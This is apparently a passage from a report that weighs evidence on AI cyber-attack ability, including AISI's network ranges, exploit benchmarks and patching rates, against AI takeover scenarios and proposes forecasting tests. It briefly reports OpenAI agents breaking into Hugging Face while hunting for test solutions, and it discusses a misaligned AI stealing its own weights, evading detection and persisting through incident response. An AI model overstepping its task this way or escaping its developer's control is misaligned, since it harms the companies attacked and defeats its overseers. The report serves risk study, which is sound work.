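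AISI's March 2026 paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models dating from August 2024 to February 2026 on these ranges. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. No model finished it, and the best single run completed 22 steps. On Cooling Tower, even the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps. Models got further when AISI raised the budget to 100 million tokens, perhaps because much of the work is trial and error.

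Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6 at the same 100-million-token limit. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so we can infer little from the failure about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

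AISI repeated the tests in May with a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump noticeably without a new release. Forecasters who use a test result therefore need to know which version AISI tested.

The rise from 3 to 6 completions may reflect only a small improvement in reliability per step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a completion rate of 30 per cent would mean a reliability of 96.3 per cent per step, and a rate of 60 per cent would mean 98.4 per cent, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the completion rate. A model that always stops partway may therefore be only slightly less reliable than one that often finishes, which makes the absence of any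 completions so far a poor guide to how long a range will remain unbeaten.

Some steps are harder than others, and a model can fail repeatedly at the same obstacle, as Mythos Preview did in Cooling Tower. Progress then depends less on average reliability than on whether a new model can get past that obstacle, which makes progress harder to predict from a trend.

Both ranges are easier to break into than a real company's network. They have no defenders or defensive software, and their designers planted flaws in them, so a solver can safely assume that a way through exists. Takeover scenarios require an AI that can get through networks whose owners tried to close every such route.

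### Zero Energy

AISI built its next major test, a range called Zero Energy, to remove that assumption. It spent five months on the range, working with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security design. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows machines belong to three "forests", for corporate work, management and research. A forest is a group of accounts and machines under one administration, so an intruder who controls one still has to break into the next. The company has a single login system, makes administrators use a dedicated workstation, and signs or encrypts its internal traffic. It also runs endpoint protection, which is software that looks for malicious activity on each computer.

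Each model started on a machine connected to this network but had no login. Its goal was to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain. A hash is a scrambled form of a password. An intruder can use this kind of hash in place of the password, so whoever has it can control the domain's Windows systems. AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints.

The designers of the Zero Energy range did not plant a route to its goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's reviewers had looked for a complete path to the goal and found none. A model that solves the range has therefore found a path the reviewers missed, which is much closer to what an AI would have to do to a real company than finding a planted route.

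AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed in every run.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
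| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost of solving the range fell by about 60 per cent in under three months, between the release of GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Most attackers could afford these prices. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra could get into only one real network in fifty, at $168 per attempt, each success would cost about $8,400. For an AI in hiding, the bigger problem would be that any of the 49 failures might expose it.

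How the models succeeded may matter more than how often they did. Help Net Security reports that they formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Long attack chains require a model to notice and repair errors in this way, which helps explain how a model can succeed 12 times out of 12 at a task with so many places to go wrong. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that AISI thought this behaviour supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the Critical level, so OpenAI is no longer the only body to have made that judgement.

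#### The forecast

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as quoted by Engadget, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had been raising its forecasts all year, according to CursDeGuvernare, but progress still exceeded them.

AISI's underestimate deserves some weight because AISI designed the test and had watched every leading model attempt its earlier ones. If well-placed forecasters keep underestimating the pace of progress, it is sensible to expect their next forecast to be too slow as well. But the error is only weak evidence about takeover itself, because people who reject the takeover story also expected AI to get this far eventually.

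AISI's forecast assumed that a model would first have to compromise the network's outward-facing machines. A mistake in a router's settings, which AISI's own review had missed, let the models skip that stage and reach protected internal services from the start. The forecast therefore failed on an easier test than the one AISI had intended, and nobody knows whether either Astra model would have finished without the mistake. The head start can't explain the whole result, however, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had it too and still failed every run.

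#### What made the test easier or harder than a real network

Besides the router mistake, several features of Zero Energy helped the models:

- There was no security team. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which shields stored login secrets, because they did not work well inside the simulation.
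- The security fixes on the machines dated from before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.
- The goal was narrow. The models had to obtain one credential, and did not have to steal a large file or keep anything running.

OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking requests were also off, so the result doesn't reflect how members of the public can use the models. This matters less for a takeover scenario, which depends on what the model could do if it were pursuing its own goals, and a developer may run versions without those safeguards internally.

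Other features made the range harder than many real networks. It had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that companies accumulate. The models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up. AISI says that a bigger budget or better supporting software might have improved the results. In a companion post for the NCSC, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks.

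The lack of cloud services could have affected the result in either direction. Most organisations now rely on an outside provider to manage their logins, and few run their networks entirely on their own premises. Skill at attacking an on-premises network may not carry over to one that uses cloud services.

The most serious limitation of the three AISI ranges as tests of end-to-end intrusion is that the model started out already connected to the target's network. Their results therefore cover everything after initial access, but not whether the model could gain that access itself. Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation and two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. The outside starting point would fill much of this gap.

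Until then, the best evidence that AI can get through the first stage comes from real incidents. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which proposes a way to score long attacks, says that a complete operation can take an expert weeks or months. It also mentions a recent end-to-end intrusion in which a swarm of AI agents worked for several days and crossed several security boundaries. That description fits the break-in at Hugging Face, which shows that AI agents can complete an intrusion against a real company. But a single incident that made the news can't show how often they would succeed, because we don't know how many other attempts failed.

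### How much ten or twelve runs can show

AISI's samples are small, and a percentage from ten attempts can be badly off. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval, here the range of true success rates under which the observed result would not be surprising. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. A model with a true rate of 7 per cent would get 3 or more successes about one time in forty, and a model with a true rate of 65 per cent would get 3 or fewer about as often.

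A model with a true success rate of 74 per cent would succeed 12 times in a row with probability 0.74^12, or roughly 2.5 per cent. A record of 12 out of 12 is therefore compatible with any true rate above about 74 per cent.

| Result | Observed rate | True rates compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, 0 of 10 | 0 per cent | up to 31 per cent |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones in April, 3 of 10 | 30 per cent | 7 to 65 per cent |
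| Newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones in May, 6 of 10 | 60 per cent | 26 to 88 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, 11 of 11 | 100 per cent | above 72 per cent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 12 of 12 | 100 per cent | above 74 per cent |

Some of the apparent progress on The Last Ones could therefore be luck. If the April and May versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, the May version would get six or more of the nine about 18 per cent of the time. Its first completions of Cooling Tower are some further evidence that it was better.

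Completions alone don't clearly separate Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6 either, since the ranges for 0 of 10 and 3 of 10 overlap. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it scores each run from 0 to 32, not just as finished or unfinished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

Small samples matter much less for Zero Energy. Both Astra models succeeded on every attempt and their predecessor never did, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain.

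The intervals describe only how often a model succeeds on that particular network, and more runs would not change that. Once a model can find the way through Zero Energy, it will probably find it again, so the twelfth success adds little to the first few. The evidence on how GPT-6.2 Astra would do against company networks in general comes from this one network, plus whatever the easier ranges add. One attempt on each of twelve different networks would be far more useful for estimating that than twelve attempts on the same one.

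The rise in the success rate from 3 in 10 to 12 in 12 matters most for scenarios that depend on a single, decisive break-in, such as Sable's theft of its own weights. An AI that can instead attack thousands of strangers at little risk could manage with a rate far below 30 per cent. The target of a single, decisive break-in is also likely to have the best security team, and none of AISI's ranges had a security team.

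### Evidence from other networks

Irregular's CyScenarioBench covers a wider range of targets in ten long scenarios. Irregular starts each one from a real incident, works out which decisions the attackers faced, and draws them as an attack tree, a diagram of the different routes to a goal and what each route requires. It then builds a new environment around the tree and keeps it private, so models can't have seen the answers in training. The environments can include monitoring tools that react to the intruder and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are fooled. In that respect they are more realistic than Zero Energy, which had neither.

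GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on these scenarios was 59 per cent, against 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also tested both models on single tasks. Sol averaged 94 per cent on tasks that simulate network attacks and 85 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, while Astra averaged 100 per cent on both. Astra's lead was therefore modest on single tasks but about twofold on whole attacks, as would be expected if success rates multiply across the steps of an attack.

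A third group of single tasks tested evasion, which generally means avoiding detection. Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51 per cent. Astra's weakness at evasion may explain some of its failures on whole scenarios, since the environments can include monitoring tools. Other failures may come from skills that single tasks don't test, such as choosing between routes, keeping track of which credentials open which machines, and recovering from a bad decision. The average scores don't show how much each contributed.

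Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, but succeeded in only 59 per cent of attempts. Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker can try again. If a failed attempt has no consequences, a model with a 59 per cent success rate will probably get in by the second or third try. If the first failure leads the defenders to lock the network down, the 59 per cent figure is the relevant one. Takeover scenarios usually assume that the AI gets only one attempt against its developer but can retry more freely against other targets.

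Irregular carried out the evaluation with OpenAI, and outsiders cannot inspect the scenarios, so they have to trust Irregular for the exact percentages. Irregular acknowledges that simulated companies can't fully reproduce real defences and people. It also says the benchmark does not yet cover several AI agents working together, which is how the Hugging Face intruders worked.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared how well ten human professionals and several AI agents found security flaws in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The team's own system, ARTEMIS, divides the work among several AI agents and checks their findings before submitting them. It came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, with nine valid flaws and 82 per cent of its submissions correct. One version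 cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. The AI agents raised more false alarms than the humans and struggled with programs that have graphical interfaces.

ARTEMIS is good evidence that AI agents can cope with the size and disorder of a real organisation, which Zero Energy's small, tidy network cannot show. It is much weaker evidence that they can complete an intrusion from end to end, because participants earned points for the flaws they found and did not have to link them into an attack on a final objective. ARTEMIS also ran on models from 2025, which are far less capable than the Astra models. ARTEMIS and Zero Energy complement each other, but nobody has measured how often a current model can start outside a real company and carry an attack through to the end.

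### A prediction for the end of 2027

The following prediction would test this. The numbers are a proposal, and someone could reasonably argue for a different threshold, but only before the test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | 20 companies, each with at least 500 employees, drawn at random from volunteers that use a cloud login service and install security fixes within 30 days. The objective is to open a marker file that only the company's top administrators can read |
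| Defender | The company's usual automated protection and security staff, who do not know about the test |
| Starting access | An internet connection and the company's name, with no login and no machine inside the network |
| Human help | None after the opening instruction. A supervisor may stop a run for safety, and a stopped run counts as a failure |
| Budget | 14 days and $5,000 of computing per company |
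| Success rate | The model opens the file at 10 or more of the 20 companies, with one attempt at each |
| Date | 31 December 2027 |

The budget is roughly 30 times the median cost of solving Zero Energy, so that supporters of a takeover story could not easily blame a failure on a lack of money. Keeping access afterwards is a separate ability and doesn't count. With 20 companies, 10 successes would rule out a true success rate below about 27 per cent, and no successes would rule out a rate above about 17 per cent. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a similar ability but doesn't depend on a count of companies.

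None of the results so far settles the prediction. Zero Energy meets the conditions on human help and budget, and its success rate is far above the threshold. But the target was a simulation, the model started inside it, and nobody was defending it. The Hugging Face break-in involved a real company with defenders, and nobody told the agents to attack it, but it was a single target that nobody had chosen in advance.

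The example below shows what each outcome would mean for a takeover story that requires this ability before 2030, compared with the rival ordinary-technology view. The probabilities are illustrative, and the example again starts with a 10 per cent chance that the story is true.

| Outcome | Probability under the takeover story | Probability under the rival | 10 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
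| 10 or more companies | 0.75 | 0.60 | about 12 per cent |
| 1 to 9 companies | 0.23 | 0.33 | about 7 per cent |
| No companies | 0.02 | 0.07 | about 3 per cent |

A success would barely raise the story's probability, because most informed people on either side should expect one after Zero Energy. A complete failure would be surprising and count heavily against stories in which an AI breaks into well-run companies within the next few years. It would count less against a story such as Karnofsky's, in which the AIs start on their own company's servers.

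The middle outcome would be the most useful for finding the weak part of a scenario, provided that the testers record where each attempt stopped. If most attempts never get past the outer defences, gaining a foothold is the obstacle, and AISI's results overstate the danger AI poses to other organisations' networks, because its tests all start after that point. If security staff catch the model halfway, the scenario depends on whether an AI can hide from them. If the model gets in only at companies that were a few weeks late with a fix, the scenario depends on how quickly AI can find new flaws in fully updated software.

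## How fast AI finds and exploits flaws in hardened software

A company that installs every fix within a month is still exposed to zero-days, which have no fix yet, and to the newest n-days, whose fixes are out but not yet installed. Exploiting either kind of flaw takes up to four tasks, which headlines about AI hacking tend not to distinguish.

Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in the code that somebody might misuse. Many such mistakes are harmless, so researchers must separately prove that a flaw matters, usually by writing an input that crashes the faulty version of a program but not the corrected one. A reliable exploit turns that crash into a way to run code of the attacker's choice nearly every time. Reliability matters because a failed attempt may crash the target and alert its owner. Getting past layered protection requires combining several exploits. A browser, for instance,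 runs web pages inside a sandbox meant to keep a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer, so an attacker who takes over the page needs another flaw to get out.

Most of the evidence comes from four sets of tests. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models known flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, gave models fixes that Mozilla and Microsoft had recently published. In FrontierCyber, Irregular gives a model a current product and an objective but doesn't plant a flaw.

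| Test | Finding a flaw | Proving it matters | Writing an exploit | Defeating further layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | No, testers supply it | Yes | Yes | One inner sandbox |
| ExploitGym | No, testers supply it | No, testers supply a triggering input | Yes | Only in a rerun with defences on |
| Anthropic's n-day study | Partly, since the fix points to it | Yes | Yes | Windows only |
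| FrontierCyber | In many challenges | Yes | Yes | Varies by challenge |

### Writing exploits for known flaws

ExploitBench tests whether AI models can exploit 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Lee and Brumley call V8 hardened because its makers have built many defences into it. Lee and Brumley left all of these defences on. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who exploits any of these flaws in the version it has deployed. Each model got a description of the flaw and the code that fixed it, and could take up to 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one action. The models were graded on 16 milestones instead of pass or fail, so the results from May 2026 show where each model got stuck.

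| Flaws (of 41) on which the model, in its best of three runs, ... | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| gained limited control inside the engine | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| got past the engine's own sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| ran code of its choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview was far ahead of the other two models in finished exploits, but would have been only moderately ahead in a test that counted crashes. GPT-5.5 did finish one exploit when it ran in OpenAI's own coding software. Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per run, or about $1,400 for each flaw it exploited, including failed runs.

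In September, less than four months after the benchmark appeared, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra scored 100 per cent on it, against 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The perfect score may partly reflect memory, since the flaws were old and the training data could include public discussion of them. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on this version and Sol 5.5 per cent. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit.

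The drop from 100 to 39 per cent should not be attributed entirely to memory. OpenAI describes the newer figures as rates of running chosen code, while an ordinary ExploitBench score also gives credit for partial progress, and the new flaws may be harder. The gap between the two models on fresh flaws is more informative, because both were tested on the same flaws with the same scoring. The newer model, released about two months after its predecessor, was seven times as successful.

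In July, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, used ExploitBench to test Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K3 scored 32 per cent but failed to run chosen code on any of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model, scored 24 per cent. The Decoder reports an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. Those models ran chosen code on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, so a score in the seventies can mean complete success on about half the flaws. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and they based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

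Later work suggests that such scores understate what some open models can do. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, found that models often declared a flaw impossible to exploit and gave up with most of their budget unused. They kept two open-weight models working for up to 2,000 turns and changed how they carried notes forward. On the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited in earlier testing, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro rose from 32.4 to 67.0 per cent of the milestones. GPT-5.5 had reached 58.6 per cent on the same flaws, though in only 300 turns. A model can reach milestones without finishing an exploit, and the gains were smaller on the harder flaws. Still, K3 might have done better with the same treatment, so forecasters should treat its score as a minimum.

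### How much the defences help

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the solutions to a test called ExploitGym. It covers far more software than ExploitBench, with 898 real flaws in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and 161 ordinary software projects. Wang and colleagues gave each model two hours per flaw, with the usual defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. The other five models exploited 92 in total, counting repeats.

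Wang and colleagues then reran the successful cases with standard defences on, including scrambling the locations of code and data in memory so that an attacker cannot predict them. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and the other five models' combined total from 92 to 3. The fall somewhat exaggerates the defences' effect, because a model that succeeded once might have failed a second attempt even without them, but it is too large to be mainly bad luck. A headline figure from a test with the defences off can therefore be very misleading.

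Against protected software, the stronger models lost a smaller share of their successes. Mythos Preview kept 29 per cent, GPT-5.5 kept about 18 per cent and the rest kept about 3 per cent. If that pattern continues, better models will gain more against protected software than one would expect from the headline scores. OpenAI has since reported ExploitGym scores of 42.4 per cent for Astra, 30.3 per cent for Sol and 30.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The highest achievable score is unknown because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

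In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview also reached the objective 69 more times, and GPT-5.5 90 more times, by exploiting a different flaw from the one it had been given. Usually the model came across a more useful flaw nearby, but occasionally it gave up on the assigned one and searched the program for another. Wang and colleagues didn't count these as successes, though an attacker would, so the official totals understate how often the models could break the software.

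### Current products with no flaw supplied

FrontierCyber comes closest to what an AI in a takeover scenario would face. Its targets are real software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. Some challenges require a zero-day, while others require the model to exploit a known flaw in a realistic configuration. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
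|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Medium | 15 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Hard | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty labels are poor guides to how well a model will do. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Astra's score of zero on Elite challenges shows a real limit, but it would be rash to infer that a model must master the Hard challenges before it can solve an Elite one.

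Astra's successes included a zero-day in a widely used open-source database, which let it run commands with the database server's permissions and which it confirmed in several versions, including the latest. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found a way for an app that was allowed only to read text messages to change or delete them. It also exploited a flaw in a common browser's engine for running web-page programs, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. With the sandbox on, the attack would have needed another exploit.

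Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's own experts had reported that Astra took over a hardened browser from inside its sandbox, which was part of the evidence for calling the model Critical. These findings can both be right, because "hardened" is a loose term, the two organisations may have tested different products, and OpenAI's experts ran a dedicated assessment while Irregular ran a standard set of challenges. The results suggest that Astra can defeat the layers of some very well-protected products when testers concentrate on them, but doesn't do so routinely. They therefore support a takeover scenario that needs one particular browser exploit more than one that needs an exploit for whatever software the AI encounters.

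### The race between exploits and patches

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. They can then exploit it on any machine until its user installs the fix, a period called the patch gap. Few experts could do this work, and it used to take them weeks. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and that a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw of 2023 took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

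Xiao and colleagues measured how long Claude models take to turn software fixes into working exploits, using 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the flaws and working exploits for eight. It finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two exploits. The exploits worked on the engine alone, so an attacker would still need a way out of the browser's sandbox.

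The tests also used 21 fixes for flaws in the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of the flaws within six hours, at a cost of about $2,200. It then wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. These cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and no other model completed one. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of the 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. All the Windows exploits require the attacker to be able to run programs on the machine already, so they are useful in the middle of an intrusion but not at the start.

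How quickly an AI produces an exploit matters only relative to how quickly owners patch their machines. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 20 days. After *t* days, the share still vulnerable is 0.5^(t/20), so 97 per cent of the machines are vulnerable to an exploit that is ready on day 1, and 50 per cent to one that is ready on day 20. The next table repeats the calculation for faster and slower patching.

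| Exploit ready after | Half patched every 5 days | Half patched every 20 days | Half patched every 43 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99 per cent | over 99 per cent | over 99 per cent |
| 1 day | 87 per cent | 97 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 20 days | 6 per cent | 50 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 59 days | under 1 per cent | 13 per cent | 39 per cent |

If owners patch at the middle rate, an attacker who speeds up from 59 days to one day reaches more than seven times as many machines. Going from a day to an hour adds only about three percentage points to the share reached. So for the known flaws AI can exploit, it has already given attackers most of the advantage that speed alone can provide. How many machines they can reach now depends mainly on how fast owners patch.

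Organisations are getting slower at patching flaws. SecurityWeek reports that in the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly data breach study, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations fully dealt with only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38 per cent. The table's 43-day column only roughly matches Verizon's figure, because a median time to finish patching leaves out machines that are never patched.

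Software makers with automatic updates deliver fixes faster, but still not fast enough. Mozilla publishes its fixes in a public code repository before releasing them to users, and the median wait for the fixes in Xiao's study was 19 days. Even Firefox users who install every update immediately are vulnerable during that time. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from roughly monthly to weekly. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 per cent of a company's machines, and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

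Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that exploited flaws started 31 per cent of breaches in Verizon's data, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time. This isn't evidence that AI caused the change, because the incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, before anyone had a model like Mythos Preview, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) explains. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to slow patching than to AI, though they expect new models to make it worse. There seems to be no comparable field data yet on how soon attackers used newly disclosed flaws in 2026, so the claim that the time has shrunk to hours rests on laboratory tests.

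In a takeover scenario, faster exploits matter most for well-run targets. A server that hasn't been updated for a year was open to attackers long before AI. A company that patches within two weeks was fairly safe from an exploit that took a month to write, but it is exposed to one that takes a day.

### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In August 2025, seven teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA contest, found 54 flaws in four hours of computing, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. That month Google announced that its Big Sleep system had found dozens of flaws in open-source software.

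The results from 2026 concern software that people already regarded as well tested. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to nearly a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives Mythos Preview to a limited group that includes operators of critical infrastructure (SecureWorld, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, 2026). OpenAI likewise limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend them to defenders.

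After finding a flaw, defenders must write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and install it on every affected machine. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, argues that AI has greatly increased the number of reported flaws while the capacity to fix them has not grown. It cites bug bounty programmes that have closed because they could not clear their backlogs. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look, so more discoveries by defenders mean more n-days (publicly known flaws that attackers can use against unpatched machines). This is a small problem for software that updates itself, but a large one for factory equipment and medical devices that owners can rarely take offline.

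Fixing most of the flaws is not enough against an attacker who can choose among the rest. Suppose a software maker has fixed 90 per cent of the flaws an attacker's AI would find. If the AI would have found ten, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If the software has three layers, with ten such flaws in each, the chance of getting through all three is 0.65³, or about 28 per cent. If the maker fixes 99 per cent instead, the chance of getting through all three falls to roughly one in a thousand. The calculation assumes that the flaws are independent, which real ones are not, but it shows why a maker that uses AI thoroughly could become very hard to attack even though a half-hearted effort achieves little.

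Fortune (2026) suggests that the advantage may go to whoever acts fastest. That is plausible, but defenders will be faster in some places and attackers in others. The makers of browsers and phones can inspect their own code before release, run the newest models on it and send out fixes automatically, so AI could well make their products safer. Organisations that depend on old equipment, or take months to install a fix, will probably become easier to attack. This would weaken scenarios in which an AI can break into anything, but would have little effect on those in which it only needs to break into many badly run networks.

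Unlike ordinary criminals, a misaligned AI attempting a takeover may have the advantage of being its developer's newest model, which no outside defender has used yet. Results on the fresh V8 flaws suggest that even a two-month lead can be valuable. Giving defenders early access, as in Project Glasswing, reduces the danger from criminals who get a model after its release, but it does much less against a model that attacks before anyone outside the company has it.

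Three kinds of data would show whether attackers or defenders are gaining. The first is the time from a flaw's disclosure to the first real attack, compared with the time owners take to patch it. The second is the share of zero-days used in real attacks that a defender's AI had already found. A rising share would mean that the bottleneck had become fixing flaws rather than finding them. The third is how often the newest model can break the newest version of a product with every defence turned on. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, that rate should fall from one version to the next even as the models improve.

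### A prediction about hardened products

Both the takeover story and its ordinary-technology rival expect models to write better exploits, so the proposed test gives the defenders a turn first.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | 20 widely used products, such as browsers, phone and server operating systems and network gateways, which an independent body selects. Each runs its newest version with all default protections on. The objective is to read a marker file that outsiders should not be able to reach |
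| Defender | Each maker has had the same model for 90 days, with at least the attacker's budget, to find and fix flaws. No security staff watch the test machines, which install updates on the day of release |
| Starting access | What a stranger has, such as the ability to send a web page, a message or a network request, with no account |
| Human help | None after the opening instruction |
| Budget | 14 days and $20,000 of computing per product |
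| Success rate | An exploit reads the file on at least 9 of 10 fresh copies, for 10 or more of the 20 products |
| Date | 31 December 2027 |

Nobody has run such a test. The closest result to a success is Astra's attack on a hardened browser, but OpenAI chose the target and its experts led the assessment, and the browser's maker had not had 90 days to use Astra. Astra's attack on an operating system would not count, because it started from an ordinary user's account. Irregular's results point toward failure, because no Elite challenge was solved.

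These probabilities are again illustrative. They start from a 10 per cent chance that the takeover story is true, and here the story needs AI to break hardened products quickly before 2030. If the model breaks between one and nine products, a result with a probability of about 0.45 under the story and 0.5 under the rival, the chance falls only slightly, to 9 per cent. The list of broken products would still be useful, because an AI that can break network gateways but not browsers could get into many companies, though it would have trouble taking over people's own devices.

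If the model breaks none, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.35, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. That would mean defenders with an equal model can close most of the openings, and the takeover scenario would have to rely on targets that patch badly or on an AI with a long lead over all others.

An AI that broke ten or more hardened products would be much more worrying than one with a high score on any current benchmark. The probability of this result might be 45 per cent if the takeover scenario is right, but only 15 per cent if defenders with the same tools can keep up. On those estimates, the result would raise the probability of the takeover scenario from 10 to 25 per cent. But each exploit would work only until the product's maker learned of the flaw and users installed the fix, so the AI would need some other way to keep control of the machines it had taken.

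## Keeping access while defenders respond

Incident response usually has five stages. Security staff first detect the intrusion, often through an alert from a monitoring tool. They scope it by finding out which machines, accounts and keys the intruder controls. They contain it by disconnecting machines or blocking traffic, then evict the intruder by deleting its programs and cancelling every password and key it may have copied. Finally, they restore the systems, often by rebuilding machines from clean copies, and fix the flaw that let the intruder in.

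Responders can remove only what they have found, so an intruder gains a lot if they underestimate how far the intrusion has spread. Suppose it has ten ways back into the network and responders have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They would find all ten only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10). Rebuilding the whole network would avoid the problem, but it might stop the company's work for weeks.

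Keeping access matters little to a thief who only copies a file, but Karnofsky's hidden AIs and Sable would have to do it for a long time. If defenders have a 1 per cent chance of finding an AI on any given day, it has an 87 per cent chance of lasting two weeks but less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting a year. To have an even chance of lasting a year, it would need a daily risk below 0.2 per cent. An AI would survive three days 97 per cent of the time at the higher risk and over 99 per cent of the time at the lower one, so researchers can't distinguish the two risks with such a short test.

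### What to measure

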